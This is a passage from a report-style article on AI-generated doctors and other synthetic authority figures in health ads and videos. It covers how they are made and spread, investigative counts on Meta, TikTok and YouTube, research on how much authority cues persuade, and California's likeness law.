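# Limits on AI-generated doctors, executives and officials in commercial video

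## What a synthetic authority figure is and how one reaches the public

A synthetic authority figure is an AI-generated person, matching no real individual, whom a video presents as a doctor, chief executive, public official or someone else in a position that viewers tend to trust. Advertisers use these figures to sell supplements, diet apps and medical products, mostly on social media. Customers give ordinary commercial software a script and a face, and it returns a video of that face speaking the script. The companies that sell the software and the sites that carry the videos have to decide whether to allow this use.

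The ads for one antifungal gel pen are a typical example. Summers examined them in October 2026 for AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking desk of the Australian Associated Press, in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*. In one ad, a man in a blue medical uniform answers an interviewer's questions about toenail fungus, dismisses the usual creams and oils, and recommends the pen. The anatomical chart behind him is titled "ANOTOLMARY FOOT" and shows a foot with four toes. In other ads, a woman called "Dr L" gives the same advice to people whose pharmacy treatment has failed. Google's SynthID Detector, which looks for a hidden watermark in the output of Google's own AI tools, confirmed that those tools had made or edited the videos. The page behind the ads was running more than 200 of them on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The seller's website claimed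 "50k+ Satisfied Customers" on the review site Trustpilot, where the company had two reviews, both one-star. Summers could not find the pen on Australia's register of medical products.

The seller stole nobody's identity. No real Dr L exists who could complain, and no licensing board can discipline her.

### From a face to a viewer

A seller can get a face for such an ad in three ways. A stock avatar comes ready-made from the library of the provider (the company that runs the generation tool) and often copies a paid actor. A custom avatar is made from footage or photos that the seller uploads, and the provider normally asks for the consent of the person shown. The seller can also describe a person in words and have the software generate one. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* lists the underlying techniques as swapping one face for another, animating a still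 photograph, and creating an entirely synthetic person. Only the last technique involves no real person whose consent the provider could seek.

404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* quotes a seller named Chang, who calls health products for older Americans "an extremely profitable niche". He usually generates people who look old because he finds them "relatable and credible". Chatbots can also supply a character's name. For *This is Medical Advice*, the blogger codysumter spent months watching 150 YouTube channels that give medical advice to older people, then asked ChatGPT 100 times for a convincing female doctor's name for such a channel. In 7% of its answers, it suggested Dr Claire Whitmore, the name of an existing channel with over 140,000 subscribers. It suggested Dr Laura Bennett in 41%. A search for the other frequent suggestions found AI-generated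 doctors using every one of those names.

The script presents the synthetic face as a doctor. Makers of these channels trade their prompts in online groups, some of them paid, and the blogger codysumter collected many of these prompts. A maker has a chatbot write an alarming title first, and then a script to match it, regardless of the evidence. The prompts tell the chatbot to introduce the speaker as a doctor who has treated thousands of patients, to make up a study with a large number of older participants, and to tell the story of a fictional patient with a name, an age and a job. The blogger had expected to find ordinary chatbot mistakes, but found that the prompts asked for false claims. Over about a hundred videos, "Dr Whitmore" described 281 patients, 36 of them called Margaret. She cited 235 studies by name or journal, of which 28 exist.

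The provider acts at the rendering stage, which is quick and cheap. Antipov (2026), in *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела*, recounts how a Guardian journalist without special technical skills built an online supplement shop and 12 virtual characters to advertise it in one working day, for under £100. She never opened the shop. A filmed ad needs an actor and a crew, any of whom might read the script and refuse to take part. With a generated ad, the provider is usually the only outside party whose system handles the script and the face before publication. That system may leave a trace in the result, such as a watermark like Google's or provenance data, which is machine-readable information in the file about which tool made it and when. AAP used such a trace to connect the antifungal ads to Google's tools, but by then Meta was already showing them.

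One way for the seller to reach an audience is to buy ads, which the platform (the site or network that shows the video) approves. AI Forensics' *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) found that since 2023 Meta had approved over 46,000 ads that promoted unapproved drugs or made deceptive health claims, and had shown them to Europeans more than 292 million times. The count is not limited to ads that show a doctor. The buyers range from sellers whose sites give no postal address, like the antifungal seller, to large companies. eMarketer's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* (2026) describes Meta's platforms as flooded with paid ads in which fake doctors promoted weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs for Medvi, an American health brand with a turnover in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

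The other way is to post videos from an ordinary account and let the recommendation system spread them. This can make money even without a product to sell. Medical videos on YouTube earn up to $10–20 per thousand views by codysumter's estimate, so the Whitmore channel's 7 million views in its first six months could have brought in $70,000 to $140,000. The channel also sells an $89 e-book, which refers readers with signs of heart failure to a chapter that doesn't exist.

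One viewer of the Whitmore channel, a 72-year-old diabetic, left a series of comments that codysumter pieced together. He thanks the doctor, takes up her routine, says he plans to secretly stop his heart medication, and about three months later reports that his real doctor has found out. By then he had halved his blood pressure pills and stopped his statins. Nobody can verify stories told in YouTube comments, but codysumter went through 15,000 comments and found other viewers who had dropped or refused treatment.

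### Three conditions and the cases at the edge

A figure in a video is a synthetic authority figure if it meets three conditions. First, it depicts no real person. Second, the video claims or implies that the figure holds a trusted position, through a title or any other sign of authority, such as a white coat, a uniform, an official seal or a boardroom. Third, the maker wants the audience to rely on that position, for instance in deciding what to buy or how to treat an illness. The man in blue meets all three conditions. A generated surgeon in a hospital drama meets only the first two, because the maker doesn't expect the audience to act on her diagnosis.

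A cloned real doctor fails the condition that no real person appears. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found footage of a professor speaking at a Public Health England conference, altered so that he talked about "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause. He isn't a menopause expert. A video like this is a digital replica, a realistic computer-generated copy of somebody's face or voice, and the person copied can object that he never consented. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls the way it works "embodied authority transfer", meaning that viewers extend to the fake the trust they already have in a physician they recognise. This can't happen with Dr L, because no viewer has seen her before. If she persuades anyone, it is only through her title, setting and manner.

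Some figures fall between a clone of a real person and an invented one. A real doctor at a well-known university has a name similar to Claire Whitmore's, and commenters defended the YouTube channel because they had found her in a web search. codysumter thinks the similarity came from the names ChatGPT tends to generate rather than from a plan. A figure with an invented face and a coincidentally similar name still counts as a synthetic authority figure. But if the maker picks a particular doctor's name and hospital so that viewers will look her up and find her, the video depicts her, even if the face isn't hers.

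The definition also excludes a human actor in a white coat, because a real person stands in front of the camera. Yet an actor posing as a cardiologist in a scripted ad misleads viewers just as much as a generated cardiologist does. A stock avatar often has an actor's face, so one could argue that it too depicts a real person. The better reading puts the stock avatar inside the definition, because the actor licensed a face, never played the doctor, and probably never saw the script. In the filmed ad, by contrast, a person had a chance to refuse the role, and each new role cost money. Anyone who wants to forbid the avatar and permit the actor has to rely on those differences, since both deceive viewers equally.

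A doctor may also approve an avatar of herself. *Doctors' perceptions of using their digital twins in patient care* calls this a Digital Twin of a Doctor, a digital replica that resembles a real doctor and can talk with patients. It falls outside the definition because it depicts a real, licensed doctor who can answer for what it tells patients. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reports a harder case in *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop*. "Dr. kim Bado", a persona that sells health books through AI-made content, turned out to be the pseudonym of the head of obstetrics and gynaecology at a German hospital. If the person on screen is invented, the figure meets all three conditions even though a licensed doctor is behind it.

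If a hospital used a wholly synthetic physician to explain accurately how to take a medicine, that physician would also meet the definition. The definition therefore includes some harmless figures.

A text-only chatbot that falsely claims a medical licence claims a position that people rely on, but it isn't a synthetic authority figure because it has no visible person. With a generated face and voice, it becomes one. It can also answer a patient's own questions, which brings it closer to practising medicine than any ad.

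A cartoon mascot normally does not count as a synthetic authority figure because no reasonable viewer takes it for a licensed professional. But the difference between the two is small. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) followed an Instagram account that began with videos of a lemon in a white coat and surgical scrubs. The account later replaced the lemon with a doctor with Asian features, and now shows an African American "Dr. Marlon Campbell" who promotes a brand of dietary supplements.

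The medical literature groups these cases differently. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) treats the medical cases as types of physician deepfake, and its keywords include both "ai physicians" and "ai impersonation". That grouping makes sense for a clinician with a misled patient, because the harm is much the same whether or not the doctor in the video exists. For a provider or a regulator, cloned and invented doctors are different problems, because only a cloned doctor is a real person who can complain and whose likeness can be matched. The article covers only medical deception, so it leaves out executives, officials and the hospital's harmless explainer.

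### How many there are

Nobody has a count of synthetic authority figures. Nearly all of the dozen or so investigations are about doctors, and the investigators mostly found their cases by searching where they expected to find some. Their findings give a minimum number but little indication of what share of health content features these figures.

The largest tally on Facebook comes from the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 profiles and pages in English and Spanish that publish AI-generated health advice, with more than 81.5 million followers between them. That total overstates the audience for fake doctors, because many of the accounts feature grandparents or healers and a person is counted once for each account they follow. About 84 of the accounts (36.2%) publish videos with AI-generated characters posing as doctors, and only 37 present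 themselves as doctors. Among the 29 doctor accounts in Spanish, 41% made unsupported claims about cancer.

Maldita.es' Instagram study is smaller, but all 25 of its accounts belong to AI-generated doctors. They had over 3.6 million followers and 397 million views in July 2026. An eighth of those views came from one video about dissolving kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice. Some 

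64% of the accounts sold products, and Meta had given three of the 25 its blue badge, which is supposed to mean that it has verified the holder's identity. After publication, a Meta spokesperson told Maldita.es that the company was investigating and had taken measures against some of the accounts.

TikTok carries both AI clones of real doctors and invented ones. For *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, searched TikTok for "doctor advice" and then followed the platform's account suggestions. In a few hours it found 18 English-language accounts, most with several hundred thousand followers. The investigators recognised three real physicians in the videos, including the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis. They did not identify other figures, such as a man in surgical scrubs recommending raw cacao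 and beetroot for clogged arteries, so the proportion of clones to invented doctors is unknown. Few of the accounts labelled their videos as AI-generated, though TikTok requires it. Most sold nothing, perhaps because their owners were building a following to make money from later.

When Science Feedback sent TikTok the list, the company replied that it had removed the accounts that broke its rule against impersonation. That rule fits a fake Garth Davis, but it's less clear that it covers the man in scrubs, who may not be impersonating anyone in particular. TikTok has also reported that 99.3% of the violating content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 came down before anyone reported it, but that percentage excludes violating content the company never found.

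Hallam, a British marketing agency, came closest to measuring what share of health videos feature AI doctors. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, it analysed 1,198 videos and found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos and in 84% of the results for "health tips". 凤凰网's *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report on the study, adds that Hallam took the 50 most popular results for each search term and that the 84% includes videos made with AI assistance. The figures therefore cover several kinds of AI video, including AI doctors, in the results of selected searches. TikTok dismissed the study as the work of "a marketing agency with commercial interests" and took down the sample videos that the Guardian had sent it.

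For YouTube, Antipov gives a figure of 1,046 channels with virtual doctors and about 1.84 billion views.

Some synthetic authority figures reach the public through paid advertising. According to eMarketer's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*, a New York Times investigation in the summer of 2026 found hundreds of ads in which AI-generated doctors and wellness gurus with made-up credentials sold supplements, largely to older women. One woman with an autoimmune condition bought a moringa supplement after seeing a Facebook endorsement, found that some of the pills were contaminated, and said her health got worse. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake AI health influencers are selling supplements* (2026) reports that some of the videos imitated real doctors but doesn't give a proportion. TikTok told the Times that it removes and bans ads with false health claims. Meta said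 it labels AI-generated ads, which leaves them running.

The largest single operation on record came to light on 1 December 2026. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, traced more than 70 fake doctors and health experts to a network around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company with €404.3 million in revenue in 2025. Indicator and six partner newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 Meta ads for the story. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports that those ads were shown 443 million times in the EU alone, and that eight in ten led to websites designed to look like health news. Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026) counted more than 22,600 of the network's ads in Spain.

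The 443 million total covers every ad in the sample, including those without a doctor. Many of the 70 personas are invented doctors but not synthetic ones. More than 3,000 ads quoted an endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman and used at least 40 different photos of her, many of them AI-generated, stock pictures or of unknown origin. Another ad showed a pencil drawing of a stomach and named a gynaecologist who doesn't exist. The network also used the names and likenesses of real physicians without permission. A provider that refused every request for a generated doctor would have stopped only part of this, since a made-up name under a stock photo needs no AI.

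Removing accounts one at a time hasn't done much either. Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors* (2026) describes a network that uses fake doctors to sell shilajit, a dietary supplement, in several languages. Polish media and influencers got one profile taken down at the start of the year, but others carried on. In the Kilo case, Meta's spokesperson declined to comment on the record and sent Silverman links to the company's standards. Kilo, the advertiser, acted first. On 20 November, while it was conducting an internal audit and receiving questions from reporters, it announced that it was suspending sales of five apps and would require genuine reviews, labels on synthetic content and proof for medical claims.

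## How much signs of authority persuade people

Sellers who generate a doctor instead of an ordinary customer expect the doctor to sell more. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how authority influences people, but much of their evidence concerns something other than selling. Studies can test whether people follow an order because of who gives it, change an opinion because an expert holds a different one, or buy a product because an expert recommends it. Purchases matter most to advertisers, but the evidence on them is the thinnest.

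A useful experiment changes the sign of authority, or authority cue, and keeps the message the same, so any difference in people's responses comes from the cue.

### Obeying an authority

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are the best-known evidence. An experimenter told a member of the public, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer and to keep raising the voltage, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the baseline version, with the learner screaming in the next room, 25 of 40 teachers gave the maximum shock. Psychiatrists who read the protocol had predicted a rate about 500 times lower.

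Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most with 40 people or fewer. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. Eight of the 14 features of the set-up that it coded affected the rate. Obedience fell when the experimenter gave no explicit direction, when an apparent fellow participant took over his role, when two experimenters contradicted each other, and when the experimenter was farther from the participant. In the version closest to an authority on video, the experimenter went away and left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts. When he left only a telephone number, 9 of 40 did.

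The prestige of the place is not among the eight features. In Milgram's matching experiments at Yale, 65% of participants obeyed with one pair of actors and 50% with another. When he moved the experiment to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 47.5% obeyed. Textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as evidence that a grand setting matters, but changing the actors moved the rate nearly as much as changing the building. The groups were too small to show how much a clinic or a boardroom adds.

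Haslam and colleagues cite archival work that found troubling gaps between Milgram's published account and what his team did, and they note a dispute over whether "obedience" is the right word. More recent experiments stop far short of Milgram's maximum of 450 volts. In the standard condition of *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, which took them to 150 volts. So people still go along with the early steps in large numbers, but that result can't show how many would continue to 450 volts.

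Milgram's percentages don't carry over to advertising, mainly because responding to an ad isn't obedience. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as doing what a legitimate authority demands even when it conflicts with one's own values. Someone who orders an antifungal pen isn't acting against their values, and the doctor in the video can't insist that they buy it.

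In the street experiments in *The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped passers-by and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime, or move away from a bus stop. They complied more with the guard. The percentages given here come from secondary sources. *Respect My Authority!*, a blog post by the clothing vendor Lead Apparel, reports that 82% picked up the bag for the guard, 64% for the milkman and 36% for the civilian, and that 89% gave the dime for the guard and 33% for the civilian. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* has the same figures for the dime. The study guide Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study* gives a sample of 153 pedestrians. If they were split evenly across the three costumes and three requests, each percentage is based on about 17 people.

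In a second experiment, Bickman varied whether people were being watched when they decided about the dime, and this made no difference to the guard's power. The result is relevant to video because a figure on a screen can't watch anyone. Bickman concluded that the uniform worked because people thought the guard had a right to ask. Yet college students who answered his questionnaires did not rate the guard as more powerful or more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian. Like Milgram's psychiatrists, they seem to have misjudged how authority affects people. A survey that asks viewers whether a white coat would sway them is therefore weak evidence either way.

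The blog post *you are what you wear* (2014) summarises a later experiment in which 85% of people complied within 30 seconds with someone who had "role authority", against 23–24% when the person had only "status authority" or none. People over 30 complied more than younger ones. This is a second-hand account of a single study. If the result holds, people comply more with someone whose occupation they associate with giving instructions than with someone of general high status, so an invented doctor would be more persuasive than an invented businessman.

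### Believing an expert

Research on belief usually gives two groups the same message, naming a credible source to one group and a doubtful source to the other. Hovland and Weiss (1951) set the pattern for this research. In their experiment, the source's effect varied a lot with the topic and mostly wore off within four weeks. The effect is often reported as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average opinions divided by the typical spread of opinions within a group. For a text on antihistamines, *d* was 0.38 straight after reading and 0.09 four weeks later. For one on atomic submarines, it fell from 0.83 to 0.17, and for one on the future of cinemas, it was close to zero both times.

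The meta-analysis *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) combined the results of many such experiments to calculate how much of the variation in people's responses the source accounted for. The average was 9%, and for experts against non-experts it was 16%. Both figures are probably too high, because they include only statistically significant findings and so leave out experiments in which the source had no effect. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of evidence without calculating an average effect. It found that credible sources usually persuaded more than others, but that under some conditions credibility made them less persuasive.

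*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) gives more useful figures because it includes weak and null results. It covers 53 data sets, with 4,502 participants, from experiments that measured opinions at least twice. The average effect (*d*) was 0.42 immediately after the message and 0.23 about two weeks later.

Suppose 100 people see a message from a credible source, another 100 see the same message from a doubtful one, and half of the 200 are persuaded. If the source made no difference, 50 in each group would be persuaded. If the correlation between source and outcome is 0.2, 60 are persuaded in the first group and 40 in the second, since (60 × 60 − 40 × 40) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.2. The average effect found by Kumkale and colleagues, *d* = 0.42, is almost the same size. With equal groups, the correlation is *d*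 ÷ √(*d*² + 4), which gives 0.42 ÷ 2.04 = 0.21. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so in this example an effect that explains only 4% of the variation means 20 more people persuaded in every 100.

The same conversion puts the other results on one scale.

| Result | Correlation | Persuaded per 100, credible against doubtful source |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Sherrell, expert against non-expert, significant studies only | 0.40 | 70 against 30 |
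| Wilson and Sherrell, any difference in source, significant studies only | 0.30 | 65 against 35 |
| Kumkale and colleagues, straight after the message | 0.21 | 60 against 40 |
| Kumkale and colleagues, about two weeks later | 0.11 | 56 against 44 |

These figures are not sales forecasts, because the conversion assumes that half of the audience is persuaded overall, and no ad comes near that. The experiments also compared a credible source with one that people had reason to distrust. A seller who doesn't use a doctor would more likely use a friendly stranger, whose credibility falls between the two, so the gain from using a doctor is probably smaller than the table suggests.

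An invented doctor has no reputation, so its credibility has to come from the title and the clothes. In surveys, patients and the public rate doctors more highly in a white coat. In *Public Perceptions of Physician Attire and Professionalism in the US* (2021), about 490 people rated models' experience at 4.9 in a white coat and 3.1 in a fleece jacket. In *Patient Preference for Physician Attire in an Orthopaedic Sports Medicine Outpatient Setting* (2026), sports-medicine patients gave a doctor in ordinary business clothes about 7.5 for both knowledge and trustworthiness. A white coat added 0.92 and 0.84 points respectively, scrubs added a quarter of a point to each, and a suit lowered trust. But the doctor's clothes and sex together explained only 5–12% of the variation in ratings. *Patients' Preference for Physician Attire in the Internal Medicine Outpatient Department* also found a preference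 for the white coat among 126 outpatients in China.

Two studies show limits to how much a doctor's white coat persuades people. In *The Effect of an Orthopaedic Surgeon's Attire on Patient Perceptions* (2020), adding a white coat to business clothes raised the share of people who picked a male surgeon as the more trustworthy from 9.4% to 26%, and a female surgeon from 5.1% to 30.6%. But many respondents saw no difference, and the coat made no significant difference to trust in a man already wearing scrubs. In every case, the coat made people more likely to identify the model as a surgeon. *Importance of physicians' attire* ranks clothes behind speech and reputation as a source of patients' confidence. An AI-generated doctor can't have a reputation, but a chatbot and a voice model can give it fluent medical speech as easily as video software can give it a coat.

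All these respondents knew they were rating doctors' clothes. None of them had to decide whether to believe a claim about toenails.

### Buying what an expert recommends

Advertising researchers call a person who vouches for a product an endorser, and a doctor recommending a heartburn drug is one of their stock examples of an expert endorser. In *The Differential Effects of Celebrity and Expert Endorsements on Consumer Risk Perceptions*, Biswas, Biswas and Das (2006) compared how experts and celebrities affected the perceived risk that a product would not work or would waste money. Experts lowered perceived risk more than celebrities did for high-technology products, but not for low-technology ones. The experts' advantage was smaller when the celebrity suited the product well.

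The expert's advantage for high-technology products was larger among consumers who already knew the product category. The study's explanation is that novices rely on any endorser, famous or qualified, because they have little confidence in their own beliefs, while knowledgeable buyers discount the celebrity but still listen to the expert. If so, a confident speaker of almost any kind may persuade a novice watching a supplement ad, and a medical title would help mainly by making the speaker seem worth listening to.

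Braunsberger and Munch (1998), in *Source expertise versus experience effects in hospital advertising*, found that people had a better opinion of both the endorser and the ad when the endorser had high rather than low expertise. A lot of personal experience had no such effect, possibly because consumers discounted experience as too subjective. A fake doctor should therefore do better than a fake satisfied customer, although the study measured people's opinions, which don't necessarily lead to purchases.

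Newer meta-analyses find the same pattern online. *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* (Ismagilova, Slade and Rana, 2020) combined 20 papers on online recommendations and found that the source's expertise affected people's intention to buy. *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) analysed 250 effects from 53 studies and found that credibility, trustworthiness and perceived expertise all shaped attitudes. These results are limited because people may not act on the intentions they state. Also, where a study asks the same people to rate the speaker and the product, those who already like the product may rate the speaker more highly because of it.

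### When the cue counts most

The usual explanation for these uneven results is that people judge a message in two ways. If they are willing and able to think about it, they weigh the arguments. Otherwise, they rely on an easy cue, such as who is speaking. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981, and Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions* graphs their data. The strength of the arguments had more impact than the source when the issue mattered to people personally, and less when it didn't.

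This fits an ad in a social media feed, where most viewers are barely paying attention. Health ads also reach people who care a great deal, such as a diabetic with a heart condition. The theory predicts that such people will scrutinise the claims, but those who have never heard of the remedy can't check what the doctor in the video tells them, however much they care.

Kumkale and colleagues found that the source had its largest effect when people had no prior opinion of the subject and little or moderate knowledge of it. In that case *d* was 0.75 straight after the message, which converts to about 68 people persuaded compared with 32, and it fell to 0.35 at the later measurement. When people with similar knowledge already held an opinion, *d* was 0.33. Their examples of subjects on which people have no prior opinion include a commercial for a fictitious product. An unknown antifungal pen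 from an unknown company belongs in the same category. When an invented doctor attacks vaccination, the white coat should make much less difference, because most adults have already made up their minds about vaccination.

Weak arguments can cancel a credible source's advantage, and sometimes reverse it. In *When credibility attacks*, Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) named the source only after people had read the message. A credible source produced more favourable attitudes than a doubtful one when the arguments were strong, and less favourable ones when they were weak. The researchers' explanation is that a credible source makes people surer of what they have just thought, and weak arguments make them think badly of the proposal. This effect gives little protection against synthetic doctors, because viewers see the coat from the first frame and hear the doctor introduced as one before any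 argument is made.

In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) report three experiments in which weak messages from credible communicators became more persuasive after a delay if people had concentrated on the communicator. Their explanation is that people later rebuild their opinion from what they remember, and they remember who was talking. The fading that Kumkale and colleagues found on average may therefore not apply to a video that features an impressive doctor but contains hardly any argument.

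*Factors influencing online health information credibility*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found that argument quality had the strongest link with credibility. But sellers can fake arguments too, as the Whitmore channel did with its made-up studies, so a viewer who ignores the coat may still be attending to invented evidence. People do notice some pseudoscience. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants' average agreement was 5.64 with an accurate AI-written health dialogue, 4.09 with a moderately pseudoscientific one and 4.03 with a strongly pseudoscientific one. The wilder claims, such as muscles generating electromagnetic fields, lowered agreement about as much as the moderate ones. Participants were not significantly less willing to share the pseudoscience than the accurate version.

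### Experiments with generated speakers

Almost no one has tested how persuasive an invented professional is when selling a product. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reviewed the literature up to this autumn and found few studies that test synthetic clinicians directly, and little evidence linking AI-generated health misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. Several related experiments each address part of the question.

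The most careful study concerns realism. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 650 American adults to imagine they had just had a dental implant. Each watched one of five videos with the same aftercare instructions. The speaker was a real woman, a lifelike avatar made with the commercial service Synthesia, or a cartoonish avatar. Each avatar appeared with and without a notice that it was AI-generated. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their likelihood of following the instructions at 6.52 after the real woman, 6.53 after the unlabelled lifelike avatar and 6.27 after the unlabelled cartoonish one. Understanding was equally good in every group.

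So a generated face does not necessarily make viewers less likely to do what a seller asks. But the avatar wasn't selling anything, and it hardly counted as an authority. Participants' comments referred to "the woman", "the lady" or "the presenter" and gave her no professional role, although the researchers think viewers probably took her for some kind of health worker. The ratings were also so close to the top of the scale that a more persuasive speaker could barely have raised them. Participants had a reason to want the advice and no reason to suspect the person giving it. A second experiment with 256 people compared a male and a female avatar in casual clothes. Women were more willing to follow the man (6.69) than the woman (6.37). The researchers concede that his jacket may have worked as a sign of authority, in which case the experiment can't separate the effect of sex from the effect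 of dress.

Other work looks at authority without a full sales pitch. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which older-looking AI doctor avatars earned more trust. It also suggests that makers deliberately exploit this bias, but an experiment on viewers can't show what makers intend. Baydili and colleagues describe two more experiments. In one, by Xie and Li, 120 participants had more difficulty detecting AI-generated health news when it came from an authoritative source, which suggests that signs of authority make viewers less alert to AI as well as less skeptical of the claim. In the other, by Xu and colleagues, 543 people accepted a correction of health misinformation more readily from a government health authority than from a chatbot or an unnamed source.

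Evidence that video itself adds much is weaker. In Lee and Hameleers's experiment on cancer prevention, which the review by Baydili and colleagues also includes, people who saw a deepfake video were more misinformed than people who read the same kind of falsehood as text. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial false beliefs.

Whether viewers notice the AI depends a lot on picture quality. In the first study of *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), participants watched either a clear video or one with reduced visual clarity, then answered whether someone had digitally altered it. Of the 162 who saw the clear version, 22 thought so, 59 were unsure and 81 thought not. Of the 171 who saw the degraded version, 126 thought so. The degraded video still scored 5.8 out of 7 for credibility, against 6.2 for the clear one. People who suspected alteration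 tended to trust the message less, but the link was moderate, with a correlation of −0.25.

*Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education* reports that patients who watched educational videos with avatars of eye surgeons generally had difficulty telling that they were AI-generated, though a few noticed something unnatural about one surgeon. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites research in which people correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The surgeons' avatars represented real doctors, and patients have good reason to trust what a clinic shows them. Viewers don't have that reason to trust a stranger's ad in a feed, and may examine it more closely or pay it little attention.

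*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) has a design worth copying. Participants chose between a human-made and an AI-made ad side by side, gave their reasons, and only at the end guessed which was which, so suspicion of AI could not affect their choice. The ads tested persuasion principles, but no comparison isolated the effect of an invented professional. The missing experiment would use one generated face and one script for a real, harmless product. Half the viewers would see the speaker in a white coat with a medical title, and half would see the speaker in ordinary clothes with no title. The experiment would then offer viewers the product for actual money and ask about AI last.

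Until someone tests this directly, the case against synthetic doctors in ads rests on an inference from two findings. A lifelike generated speaker can do about as well as a filmed one, at least when nothing is for sale. When the message is the same, a credible source immediately persuades roughly 60 people for every 40 persuaded by a less credible one, and the gap is wider when the subject is new to them. If both findings hold in a social media feed, a generated doctor should persuade about as well as an actor in the same coat, and better than the same face without it. The second finding is more secure because it rests on dozens of experiments, though these used sources that participants believed were real and mostly predate online video. The first rests largely on a single study whose participants stood in for dental patients.

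The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. People in the experiments were paid to watch, whereas people scrolling a feed half-watch a video for a few seconds. That should make a doctor's coat more persuasive relative to the argument, but the ad may also make no impression at all. Even an effect half the average in the literature, about 55 people against 45 on the same scale, would be worth a few minutes of rendering to a seller whose ad runs millions of times.

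## Consent and likeness

A doctor's white coat affects viewers in much the same way whether the face shown with it is stolen, licensed or invented. If the face belongs to a real person, that person's complaint depends on whether it was stolen or licensed, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with such complaints by requiring consent. Consent can settle whether a seller may use someone's face, voice or name, for what purpose and for how long, but a video made with consent can still mislead viewers.

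### A real doctor, cloned

A doctor who finds an AI-generated copy of herself advertising pills can often rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image and voice. Most American states recognise this right in some form. English law has no general equivalent, so the professor whose AI-generated likeness Full Fact found talking about "thermometer leg" would need other legal grounds for a claim.

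California's law on the commercial use of a person's likeness is section 3344 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1971. GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reproduces the current text. Anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, photograph or likeness to advertise a product, without prior consent, owes that person $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. Most doctors have no endorsement fees to lose, so the profits are probably the main reason to sue. To recover them, the doctor has to prove only the seller's gross revenue from the use, and the seller has to prove its expenses. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, which makes a doubtful case risky.

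In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled on a Samsung ad that showed a robot in a blonde wig and gown, evoking the game-show host Vanna White. It held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's section 3344, though she could still sue under judge-made law. SB 1111, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, explicitly adds digital replicas to the section. The replica must be highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual. Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025) had already interpreted an October 2025 amendment as extending liability to digital replicas. That amendment also lets a victim seek a court order, and a seller who receives a takedown order normally has two business days to comply.

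SB 1111 also makes it false impersonation under the Penal Code to use a digital replica with the intent to impersonate someone. It removes a presumption that favoured employers whose ads showed an employee incidentally, so a clinic that reuses a staff doctor's picture can no longer rely on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) calls the presumption outdated because anyone can now edit a photograph. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before over a requirement to warn consumers, and the sponsors left that requirement out of SB 1111.

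Section 3344 still has gaps. Advertising media are liable only if their owners or employees knew the use was unauthorised. A platform would probably claim this protection until the doctor notifies it. The section doesn't mention the companies whose tools make the replica. A right to the seller's profits is hard to enforce against a seller with no postal address.

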